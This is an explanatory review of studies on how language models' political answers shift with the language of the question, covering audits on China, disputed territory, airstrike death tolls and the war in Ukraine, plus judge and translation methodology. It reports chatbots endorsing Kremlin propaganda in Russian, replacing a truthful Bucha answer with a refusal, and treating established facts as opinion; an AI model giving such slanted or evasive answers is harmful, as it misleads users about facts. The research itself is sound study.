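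Qi and colleagues also edited one model's weights so that it would state in English that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. The false answer spread to Spanish and Vietnamese, which had high RankC scores with English, but much less to Hungarian and Greek. This fits the Llama 2 experiment, in which the effect of Chinese scripts was strongest in languages that share Chinese characters. The models they tested are small and old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

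### Newer consistency tests

RankC suits questions with one-word answers and needs probabilities that many chatbots don't disclose. Some newer tests therefore let models write freely. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) drew 20 answers per fact from each of four models, varying the wording of the question, and compared how often each answer appeared in each language. The models' behavior was "systematically unstable" across languages. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built a set of 60,000 facts in 12 languages and found that the training method that most improved consistency did not carry over to free writing. Political audits should therefore use open questions if those are what users ask.

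Consistency is also easy to confuse with accuracy, because a model that is always right is always consistent. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) addresses this by sorting pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, and comparing methods within each group. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) instead measures the fraction of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in the other language. Claims that the model gets wrong in both languages therefore don't count as agreement. This works for claims about national borders, but in a political audit it would require an agreed correct answer for every question.

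*MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, reports that GPT-4o was more accurate than two open models on difficult knowledge questions but less consistent across languages. It also reports that answers in most languages agree with the English answers more than with each other, on average. English is therefore a convenient baseline, but it isn't isolated from the other languages, and text in one language may well affect answers in another.

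A model's answers shouldn't always match across languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) criticizes tests that treat Spanish doctors' answers as correct in every language without consulting doctors elsewhere. Someone who asks in Finnish when to vaccinate a child probably wants the Finnish schedule. The language of a question might also change which government "we" refers to, but it shouldn't change a death toll.

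### A worked audit

Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 politically sensitive questions about China and 200 control questions about other subjects, each in both Chinese and English. A judge reads each pair of answers and picks the one that is kinder to the government or other subject being discussed. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Questions | Pairs | Chinese answer kinder | Share |
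|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Control | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The control questions are there because a model might sound warmer in Chinese about everything. Here it doesn't, and the difference between the two shares is 25 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two shares is

$$(p_1-p_2)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With *p*₁ = 0.75, *p*₂ = 0.5 and 200 pairs in each group, the square root is 0.047 and the interval runs from about 16 to 34 points. The interval accounts for chance in the sampling of questions, but not for a biased judge or a bad translation, and it assumes that the 400 pairs are independent.

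An average of 50% on the control questions can also mislead. The two answers might be equally favorable in every pair, or the Chinese answer might be strongly favored on half the questions and the English answer on the other half. Waight and colleagues saw signs of the second pattern in their controls. With that pattern, a different choice of control subjects could change the average a lot, so researchers should publish the results for each question.

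### Errors by the judge

Suppose the judge picks the wrong answer in 10% of pairs, whichever language the kinder answer came from. If the true share is *p*, the judge will on average report

$$0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.1+0.8p$$

The judge's mistakes turn a true share of 75% into a measured 70% but leave a true share of 50% unchanged, so a true gap of 25 points shrinks to 20. If the 150 and 100 in the table are the judge's own counts, correcting for its mistakes gives true shares of about 81% and 50%, and a gap of about 31 points, with an interval of about 20 to 43. Random mistakes by the judge can hide a difference between languages, but on average they don't create one.

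The correction requires knowing the judge's error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of the same answers, estimating the judge's error rate separately for each of the two verdicts, and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. If people labeled 100 pairs and disagreed with the judge on 10, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 17%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected gap between about 28 and 38 points.

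A slanted judge is more dangerous because it can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the Chinese answer is more favorable in half of the sensitive pairs and half of the controls. On sensitive questions, however, the judge mistakes official phrasing for favorability and picks the Chinese answer in 20% of the pairs where the English one is more favorable. It will then report 60% for the sensitive questions and 50% for the controls, a false gap of 10 points. Comparing against the controls can't remove this slant because it affects only the sensitive questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that in close comparisons even a modest leftover bias can reverse the apparent direction of a result. It also advises against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on different models' answers, and the same caution should apply to sensitive and control questions.

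Published tests suggest that 10% may be optimistic. Most report kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. One study covered in the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found a kappa of 0.49 between people and LLM judges when they compared two answers, and 0.31 when they rated answers one at a time. With two equally common verdicts, 0.49 corresponds to agreement on about 75% of pairs. If the LLM judge were wrong in every disagreement, and erred at the same rate in both directions, the measured gap would be half the true gap. People also disagree with each other, so the judge's real error rate is probably lower than 25%.

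LLM judges also change their verdicts with the language of the text. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had models judge the same content in different languages. GPT-4o was the most consistent, but its best kappa was 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a judge reached its highest kappa, 0.55, on a test where it was right only 56% of the time.

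A result about refusals needs less human checking than one about tone. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found relatively high agreement on explicit signals such as refusals, at least for questions about violence, and weak agreement on cultural sensitivity. Favorability is probably somewhere in between.

A judge may favor answers in one language, so researchers can translate the answers and have the judge compare each pair twice, once with both in English and once with both in Chinese. Waight and colleagues, who used human and LLM judges, did this. They also tried a second LLM judge and corrected some results with human labels. A second LLM judge helps only if its biases differ from the first's. Human labels are the better check, because two models trained on many of the same web pages may share a slant.

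### Translation errors

Translation can change a question enough to make a model look worse in one language. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where the right answer is the same in every language. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined 250 school problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. About 10 points of that difference came from a scoring program that couldn't read French number formats, in which "2.000" means two thousand. Correcting the questions raised the French score by another 8.4 points. The English score also rose a little, and the gap fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

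Some of the errors were small. The German version of one problem asked how many girls were in the Girl Scouts, while the English asked how many were not. Another changed "every second glass" at a reduced price to "each additional glass". In a political audit, a missing "not" would reverse the question, and there would be no answer key to reveal the mistake.

Machine translation has similar problems. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied English tests that DeepL had translated into other European languages. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, even after the team controlled for faults in the English and whether the model could solve the original. One French version translated "wrong" in a moral question as *faux*, meaning factually false. Errors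 like these don't average out as a test gets longer. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that translation effects are a systematic bias that can change a test's conclusions.

These figures measure accuracy, so they can't be applied directly to favorability. Political terms may be harder to translate than arithmetic, because a dictionary equivalent can have a different tone. The Chinese word *xuanchuan* can mean either "propaganda" or the more neutral "publicity", and the translator's choice makes the English question more or less hostile.

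Researchers usually check translated questions by back-translation, in which a second translator puts the question back into the original language and the researcher compares the two versions. In their cross-country study, Waight and colleagues back-translated 108 questions per language and used a program to score how similar the versions were in meaning. Such a score might hardly change when a "not" disappears, so a bilingual reader should also check the questions. Programs that find translation errors can't yet fully replace that reader. When Thellmann and colleagues compared five of them with professional translators, the best, GPT-5.2, scored 0.55 on a scale where 1 means it marked exactly the same errors as the translators.

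A good back-translation doesn't prove that the first translation was good. One German problem had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", and most models inferred the intended meaning and solved it. A capable translation model could likewise correct a mistake when translating back, so the researcher wouldn't see it. Using two independent translations of each question is safer, because a real political difference should appear with both. The answers need the same care, because softening a harsh phrase in translation before the judge reads it will change the measured gap.

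### Dropped refusals and the choice of questions

A judge can't compare an answer with a refusal, so researchers often drop such pairs. This would hardly matter at the average rate that Noels and colleagues found, 3.3%, but refusals can cluster in one language and on the most sensitive questions. Suppose the researcher in the worked audit had started with 240 sensitive questions and dropped 40 because the model refused them in Chinese. Depending on how many of the 40 missing Chinese answers would have been kinder, the total could be from 150 to 190 out of 240, or 63% to 79%. The gap could then be from about 13 to 29 points, before allowing for any other error.

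Researchers can control for this by reporting refusals in each language alongside the favorability gap, and by showing these two extremes. Scoring refusals as neutral wouldn't solve the problem, because a refusal to discuss a massacre may suit the government very well even though it contains no praise.

The choice of questions can matter even more. It probably explains much of the difference between NewsGuard's figure of about 33% for false Russian stories and the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. Fact-based tests have the same weakness. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, three types of fact (twin cities, shared borders and official languages) make up two-thirds of the claims, so the overall score mostly reflects how models handle geography.

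Researchers can limit selection bias by choosing questions before they see any answers, preferably from a source that someone else compiled, such as a log of real users' questions. They should also word each question in several ways, because a model that tends to agree with the user will seem hostile to the legislature when asked "Is the legislature corrupt?" and friendly to it when asked "Does the legislature represent the people?"

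Many questions also come from a few templates. The 144 questions about China in the Llama 2 experiment, for instance, came from about 20, and several of those ask the same thing about a dozen institutions. If a model treats such questions alike, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. Suppose the 200 questions in each group of the worked audit came from 20 templates of ten questions each, with a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts within a template. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the interval would widen from 16–34 points to about 7–43. Researchers can allow for this by clustering standard errors by template, but writing more varied questions is better.

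### Repeated runs and model updates

A model can give different answers to the same question because the software picks each token partly at random. In the worked audit, this randomness could add a standard error of at most about 4.7 points to the gap. That maximum assumes that each verdict on a sensitive pair is an independent draw with a 75% chance of favoring Chinese, and that each control verdict is a coin toss. The randomness would add no error if each question got the same verdict on every run. Few audits publish enough repeated runs to show where a real model falls between these extremes.

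Asking each question several times and averaging the results for that question reduces the effect of random variation between runs. Ten runs would cut the random part of the standard error by about two-thirds. Ten runs of 200 questions still aren't equivalent to 2,000 independent questions, because the runs share the same wording and translation. Comparing two batches of English answers to the same questions also provides a baseline. If two batches in one language differ as much as Chinese and English answers do, the difference between languages is weak evidence that language affects the answers.

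Averaging can't help when the model itself changes. Companies update chatbots without renaming them, and may send some questions to a smaller model to save money. There is little direct evidence on how much this affects political comparisons, but the mathematics test gives a rough idea of the possible effect. On the corrected problems, GPT-5 did equally well in English and Telugu, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano did 7.6 points worse in Telugu. A researcher who tested English in March and Telugu in April, after a switch to the smaller model, would mistake the change of model for a difference between languages.

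Researchers should ask the questions in both languages at the same time, use a dated version of the model where the company offers one, and turn off web search. They should also repeat the audit when a new version appears. A change in the result wouldn't necessarily mean that the training text had changed. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could have its model translate every question before answering, which would remove the gap between languages without changing the state's influence on the training text.

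## What paired questions show about sensitive events and territorial disputes

The language of a question changes a model's answers much more on some political subjects than on others. The evidence is strongest on Chinese leaders and institutions, on which several teams have found the same pattern by different methods. Researchers have also found differences on disputed borders, airstrike deaths and the war in Ukraine, although one study of historical disputes found almost none.

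### Chinese leaders and institutions

In the fourth of their six studies, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Seventy questions were about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and 191 were about other subjects. Nine research assistants read each pair of answers and chose the one that reflected better on the leader, institution or country in the question. Both answers in a pair appeared in the same language, so one was a translation and might have read like one. The team chose that language at random, so any awkwardness from translation would have affected Chinese and English answers about equally.

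On questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt. On the other questions, 52.8% did, about what guessing would produce. The 22.5-point gap is close to the one in the previous section's invented audit. If the questions are independent, the 95% margin of error is at most about 12 points, so chance is a poor explanation.

The team then used LLM judges to cover more models, with 828 questions about six countries. The table gives the results for China.

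| Model | LLM judge | Chinese answer kinder to China |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Claude Opus | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | Claude Opus | 88.2% |

On questions about Britain and the United States, the judges did not clearly favor the answers in either language, so the models' Chinese answers were not more positive about every government. Correcting the results with human labels changed them little.

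For both companies, the more capable model had the bigger gap. These models may have memorized more official text, or their answers may have been easier to tell apart, so that the judge's errors shrank their gaps less. Two pairs of models are too few to tell.

The Chinese answers were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in 53.5% to 77.8% of pairs, a pattern Waight and colleagues call spillover. It could come from Chinese state media, which are generally friendly to both governments, or from English-language pages that are unusually hostile to them. The Llama 2 experiment only weakly supports the first explanation, because the scripted news mainly affected answers about China.

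### Questions from real users

For their fifth study, Waight and colleagues used 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every commercial model they tested again gave answers more favorable to Xi and the Party in Chinese than in English.

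Ordinary users therefore probably see the difference, at least when they ask about Xi or the Party by name. Many also pass the text on, so a slanted answer could reach people who have never used a chatbot. In a WildChat sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, while 30% were for information or opinions.

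### Current models

These tests date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues later repeated the audit on current models, as they did with their phrase test. Every model still gives more favorable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models' Chinese answers tend to be more favorable than those of the older models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a good example of what paired prompts can miss. Its answers are overwhelmingly favorable to China in both languages, and its English answers contain official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". To compare models directly, the team had an LLM judge compare nine models' answers in the same language, two at a time. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score β such that

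$$P(\text{judge finds model } i \text{ kinder than model } j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest in both English and Chinese. In a paired test, a model that praised the government equally in both languages would score 50%, the same as a neutral one.

Previous research also found a difference between companies. Waight and colleagues reported that an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, gave more favorable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions when both answered in Chinese. But a model can favor one government without rating its rivals poorly. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), an audit of how four leading models rate world leaders, reports that DeepSeek favored China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

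### Human rights and social problems

Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Red AI?*, looked more closely at how answers differ. They wrote 533 questions based on official documents in which the American and Chinese governments criticize each other, such as human rights reports. They asked GPT-3.5 each question in English and Chinese and judged by hand whether the two answers agreed. GPT-3.5 is now outdated, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest, but the kinds of disagreement are still worth knowing.

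The Chinese and English answers agreed on 72.6% of the questions about China and about 83% of those about the United States. They agreed on only 85.3% of a comparison set of 184 science questions, so general unreliability could account for around half of the disagreement about China. But it can't explain why the Chinese answer was more favorable to China in 58 of those 73 disagreements. In the 45 disagreements about the United States, the English answer was more favorable to the country only 22 times.

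In 40 of the 73 disagreements about China, the two answers gave contradictory facts. For example, when asked whether children registered as rural residents can attend urban public schools, the model said in Chinese that they have the same educational rights as urban children, but in English that the registration system excludes them. In 20 other cases, the answers took opposite positions. In one, the model said in Chinese that the government can represent the will of the people, but in English that this is unlikely in a one-party system with strict control of the media. In the remaining 13, the model avoided the question in Chinese but answered it in English.

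Zhou and Zhang also scored the tone of each answer as −1 for negative, 0 for neutral and 1 for positive. The averages were all negative because the questions were about widely criticized problems.

| Questions about | Chinese answers | English answers |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.16 | −0.56 |
| The United States | −0.32 | −0.33 |

They conclude that the model was more tolerant of "its own" country in each language. That conclusion depends on comparing numbers within a column, which come from different questions, and the questions about one country may have been harsher. The numbers within a row come from the same questions. For the United States, they are almost identical in the two languages, so nearly all of the effect of language is on answers about China.

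### Taiwan, Xinjiang and other disputes with the United States

To cancel out a model's tendency to agree, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, use two opposite forms of every statement. One form for Taiwan is that a formal American commitment to defend the island would do more to preserve stability in the Taiwan Strait than to undermine it. The other form swaps "preserve" and "undermine". The model must choose one of four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and its choice gets a score between −2 (most pro-China) and +2 (most pro-US). If *a* is the score for the first form and *r* is the score for the reversed form,

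$$\text{net bias}=\frac{a+r}{2},\qquad \text{swing}=\frac{|a-r|}{2}$$

A model that agrees with both statements about Taiwan scores +1 on the first and −1 on the second, so its net bias is 0 and its swing is 1. A model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second scores +1 on both, so its net bias is 1 and its swing is 0.

The revised version of the paper covers recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and seven subjects, including Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea. All 11 models were more pro-China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 on average and by at least 0.49. The average shift in Portuguese was only 0.12, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin rather than a general result of switching from English. The Mandarin shift was about as large as the average difference between American and Chinese companies' models (0.87), so an American model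 answering in Mandarin can end up close to a Chinese model answering in English.

The study used only one statement per subject, so even with 64 runs of each form in each language, it gives little information about how the models would respond to other statements. The zero point is also somewhat arbitrary. On the dominance of the dollar, American models averaged −1.02 and Chinese ones −1.16, which probably reflects the statement more than sympathy for Beijing. Comparing languages is safer because it doesn't depend on where zero lies.

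### Disputed territory

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, used Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes to build BorderLines, a set of 726 questions about 251 territories in 49 languages. Each question asks which of the claimants a territory belongs to. The model gets it in English and in the main language of each claimant. The consistency score for a territory is the percentage of language pairs in which the model names the same country:

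$$\text{consistency}=\frac{100}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]$$

Here *n* is the number of languages, *c*ᵢ is the country the model names in language *i*, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two countries match and 0 otherwise. In one example, a model assigns Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, to Spain in Spanish and English but to Morocco in Arabic. One of the three language pairs matches, so the score is 33.

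GPT-4 averaged 70.8 for consistency, while random answers would average 43.5. Its score was slightly less than halfway between guessing and full consistency. The other models scored between 50.7 and 67.6. For territories that one country controls, GPT-4 named that country 76.9% of the time in the country's own language and 63.2% of the time in the languages of the other claimants.

The score counts only the choice of country, so it can overstate or understate how much two answers differ. On Crimea, GPT-4 chose Russia in Russian and Ukraine in Ukrainian, which counts as complete disagreement. But a reader would have learned much the same from either answer. The Russian one qualified its choice with "but it should be noted", and both explained that Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and that the international community did not accept this. On Taiwan, GPT-4 chose the Republic of China, the island's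 official name, in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese. This counts as full agreement, but only the Traditional answer mentioned that Beijing claims the island.

Instructions also had a strong effect. For GPT-4, the difference between the controlling country's language and the others was 13.7 points with a plain prompt. It fell to 6.9 with instructions to answer as a UN peacekeeper and follow the territory's internationally recognized status, and rose to 20.4 with instructions to answer as a citizen of the claimant country.

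Not all of this inconsistency is the imprint of state censorship, since Spanish-language pages would describe Ceuta as Spanish even without government influence. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current ones may be more consistent.

### Deaths in airstrikes

Death tolls are a good test because a translator can hardly change the tone of a number. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) randomly sampled 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of conflict events. They gave GPT-3.5 the date and place of each strike and asked how many people had died. They asked 50 times in each language, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish ones.

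The estimates were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with uncertainties of 11 and 12 percentage points. These figures exclude answers that denied the strike or described a different event, which were much more common in the attacker's language. Counting those answers as zero deaths would widen the average difference to more than 50%. In Turkish, the model often described 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave. Steinert and Kazenwadel trace this to an incident in February 2021, when the Kurdish militant group PKK killed 13 Turkish captives.

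Answers to more general questions about what had happened in each strike also differed by language. The Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and the Hebrew answers used "terrorist" more than six times as often.

GPT-3.5's estimates were too high in both languages, so the lower Hebrew figures don't show that the Hebrew answers hid deaths that the Arabic ones reported. Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up the Israeli strikes in Arabic news reports and found death tolls that matched the database and were well below the model's numbers. The model had probably substituted figures from larger and better-known attacks, or running totals for a whole conflict. Arabic media cover such attacks more heavily, so there would have been more high figures in Arabic for it to draw on.

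The Turkish denials look more like an effect of missing text. The researchers found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. Censorship could have caused the missing reports, but so could a lack of interest among editors and readers. A small GPT-4 test on ten strikes from each conflict showed differences in the same direction.

### Russia's war in Ukraine

In January 2026 the research project Policy Genome published an audit of six chatbots on seven facts about the war in Ukraine. The project put each question to the chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian, as its founder explains in the Kyiv Independent. One question was whether Ukraine had staged the 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, which is a false claim the Kremlin has spread (Euronews, 2026).

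The largest differences came from Alice, the assistant from the Russian company Yandex. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) found that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of seven Russian answers (86%) and refused six of the same seven questions in English. Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice producing a truthful answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. This suggests a filter separate from the model. If so, that refusal is not part of the imprint of censorship on the model itself.

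DeepSeek answered accurately in English and Ukrainian, but two of its seven Russian answers used Kremlin terms, calling Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup" and the invasion a "special military operation". A Chinese regulator would have little reason to require these terms only in Russian, so they more likely come from Russian-language text, either in the training data or in live search results.

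ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright, but some of their answers treated established facts as matters of opinion. One model, for example, answered that who provoked the war "depends on one's perspective". Each chatbot gave only 21 answers, 18 to 20 of them correct, so the audit could easily have missed modest differences between languages in these four.

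### A study that found little difference

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, found that changing the prompt's language seldom changed how four models, including Russia's GigaChat-Max and China's Qwen2.5, judged competing national views of historical events. They collected 109 events, each involving two of Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States. Each prompt contained a neutral description of the event and both countries' views. The model could choose either view, or answer that both were equally correct or both were wrong. The team used Google Translate to translate the English prompts into Russian, French and Simplified Chinese.

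The fixed options may be part of the explanation, since they can't register a change of tone or a missing fact, but they can't be all of it. Guey and colleagues also used fixed options and found a shift in every model, including GPT-4o mini, which was in both studies. Salnikov and colleagues' format can also register large changes. When they told GPT-4o mini to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose China's view in 95% of its answers about disputes with the United States, up from 19%.

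A likelier reason is that the prompt supplied both accounts. In most paired tests the model has to recall what happened, and the language of the question affects what it recalls. Here it only had to compare the two accounts. They were also fairly mild, which may have given it little reason to reject either one. The Soviet account of the Greek Civil War, for example, describes support from "certain Western powers" as undue intervention. Llama 4 Maverick judged the two sides equally correct for more than half the events in several pairs of countries.

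The choice of events may matter too. Some are recent, such as American sanctions over Hong Kong, but many are as old as the Pig War of 1859, a border dispute between Britain and the United States. Few governments today have a reason to censor or script accounts of that dispute. Only 14 events were between China and the United States, so a moderate shift on those might be hard to detect. Researchers could test these explanations by asking the models open questions about the same 109 events, first with the two accounts in the prompt and then without them.

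## Whether state media control explains the differences between languages

A model that is kinder to a government in that government's own language may have learned this from state-controlled news. But it may also have learned it from patriotic citizens, or it may just be weaker in that language. Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the press is part of the explanation. They acknowledge that none of their six studies proves this alone, and say that it is the explanation that best fits all six. Their reasoning amounts to four premises:

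1. Where one state controls the press of a language, much of the political text in that language is state-shaped.
2. Such text makes a model's answers more favorable to the state.
3. A model's answers in a language draw mostly on text in that language.
4. Other causes explain the pattern across languages less well.

If all four are true, media control causes part of the gap between languages. The first three imply some effect, but it could be too small to notice. Researchers need the fourth before they can treat the measured gaps as evidence of that effect.

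The Llama 2 training experiment supports the second premise, at least for Chinese. The first premise also has direct support only for Chinese, because Waight and colleagues did not search training text for Vietnamese or Turkmen state media. The third premise is less obvious than it sounds. A reviewer for *Nature* objected that the main result was predictable from how models are trained. The team replied that models share weights across languages and that post-training in one language can carry over to others, so the differences could easily have evened out.

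### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study tests whether the Chinese pattern holds elsewhere. It covers language-exclusive countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Most Vietnamese text comes from Vietnam, so its government can influence much of it, whereas no single government has that much influence over Spanish text. The language also had to be an official national language, appear in Common Crawl and be one that GPT-4o translates reliably. This left 37 countries. China, with about 71% of Chinese speakers, would have narrowly qualified, but the team excluded it because they had already studied it separately.

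Waight and colleagues measured media control with the World Press Freedom Index, in which Reporters Without Borders scores countries from 0 (least free) to 100. They averaged the scores for 2022 and 2023.

| Band | Score | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 85–100 | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden |
| Satisfactory | 70–85 | Czechia, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, South Africa |
| Problematic | 55–70 | Armenia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Georgia, Greece, Haiti, Hungary, Israel, Japan, Malta, Nepal, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Ukraine |
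| Difficult | 40–55 | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand, Uzbekistan |
| Very serious | 0–40 | India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan, Vietnam |

The team wrote 4,941 prompts about these countries. Most countries had 15 prompts about the country as a whole, 84 about its institutions and 36 about its leaders. In early 2025 the team put each prompt to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, in English and in the country's own language. An LLM judge then compared each pair of answers in both languages, as in the Chinese audit, and chose the one more favorable to the country.

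For all four models, the judge tended to prefer the answer in the country's own language over the English one more often where the press was less free. For the freest countries, Claude's answers were about equally favorable in both languages, while the GPT models' answers were somewhat less favorable in the country's own language.

The pattern appeared in questions about institutions and the country as a whole. It was much weaker in questions about leaders, especially with Claude, which the team attributes to Claude's reluctance to discuss politicians. The choice of leaders may also have weakened it, because in most countries two of the four were opposition figures, whom a state-controlled press has little reason to praise.

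The press freedom index is an imperfect measure of state control because it also counts economic pressure on newspapers and the safety of journalists. A country could score badly because criminals attack reporters, even if its government never dictates what they write. At another reviewer's suggestion, the team repeated the analysis with five measures from V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, including how often a government censors political information online. The results were very similar, except that the government's technical capacity to censor was a weaker predictor. Haiti, for example, has limited press freedom, but its government has little capacity to block websites.

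### Current models

The team has since rerun the study on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the page that presents the results, a panel of six models judged most of the answers. The correlation between press freedom and the share of own-language answers judged more favorable is −0.89, so a linear fit on press freedom accounts for about 79% of the variation in that share between countries. A chart in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the research team's article for the political science website Good Authority, shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5 alone.

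The correlation measures how closely countries follow the line, not how steep the line is, so it doesn't mean that newer models have larger gaps. The correlation also includes China as a 38th country, using answers to a different set of questions. China has one of the least free presses in the world and a large gap, so including it probably strengthens the correlation a little.

Unlike the original study, the rerun also excluded any prompt that a model refused in either language. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5% of the prompts, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's result probably leaves out many of the most sensitive prompts.

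### Vaccine schedules

Waight and colleagues tested the mechanism without propaganda by asking models when children should get their vaccinations. Health ministries, like state media, publish a lot of standardized text in their country's language. But vaccine schedules contain no praise, and the answers are numbers, so no one has to judge their tone. If models draw on text in the language of the question, they should give a country's own schedule more often when most speakers of its language live there.

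The team collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries, each giving the age for one dose of one vaccine. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus for each age in months, using the country's main language. The models most often gave the American age, in 65% to 78% of cases. Many countries recommend the same age as the United States, so the team focused on the 487 recommendations that differ.

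For those, GPT-4o gave the country's own age an estimated 8% of the time if the country had 60% of its language's speakers, and almost 17% of the time if it had 98%. The other two models also did better when the country had a larger share of its language's speakers.

This supports the third premise but also suggests a limit to it. Even in a language spoken almost entirely in one country, GPT-4o gave the wrong age about five times out of six. Across all the recommendations that differed from the American one, the models gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time. Text from one country can evidently dominate answers in many languages.

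The questions also never named a country. Someone asking in Japanese almost certainly wants Japan's schedule, while someone asking in German could be in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. A model that had learned every schedule from English pages, and used the language of the question only to guess where the user lived, would produce the same trend. Naming the country in the question would help separate these explanations. The political questions named the country, so this problem doesn't affect them.

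### Which text an answer draws on

*Faux Polyglot* (2024) tested the third premise by giving models documents along with each question. The models based 42% of their answers on documents in the language of the question and 30% on those in other languages. Most of the rest used neither. That is a clear preference, but a model reading supplied documents may behave differently from one relying on its training.

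In other tasks, the language of the prompt has almost no effect. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models used a fixed rubric to score countries' political development over time. Translating the prompt moved the scores by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average, much less than the differences between models. The models often wrote out their reasoning in English even when the prompt was in another language. Salnikov and colleagues also found only marginal differences between languages when the prompt supplied both countries' accounts of an event. The third premise therefore seems to hold best for open questions like those Waight and colleagues asked.

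Even where state media control explains a difference between languages, a model's answer may not be traceable to particular pages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared an open model's answers to moral questions with its training text and found little word-for-word copying in any language. If the same is true of political answers, state text would influence them mostly through its overall volume and slant, and searching for copied sentences would miss most of the effect.

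### Opinions on the war in Ukraine

In September 2026 a much larger comparison of languages tested newer models on a single subject. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in 112 languages. The statements came in ten pairs. One pair says that Russia's historical ties to Crimea, or Ukraine's internationally recognized borders, provide a legitimate basis for a claim to the peninsula. Each model rated each statement ten times in each language, for a total of 67,200 ratings. The balance for language *l* is

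$$B_l=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\left(\bar y_{mlRt}-\bar y_{mlUt}\right)$$

Here *ȳ* is the average of the ten ratings that model *m* gave to the pro-Russian (*R*) or pro-Ukrainian (*U*) statement on topic *t*. If a model's agreement ratings averaged 20 out of 100 for the pro-Russian statements and 90 for the pro-Ukrainian ones, the balance would be −70.

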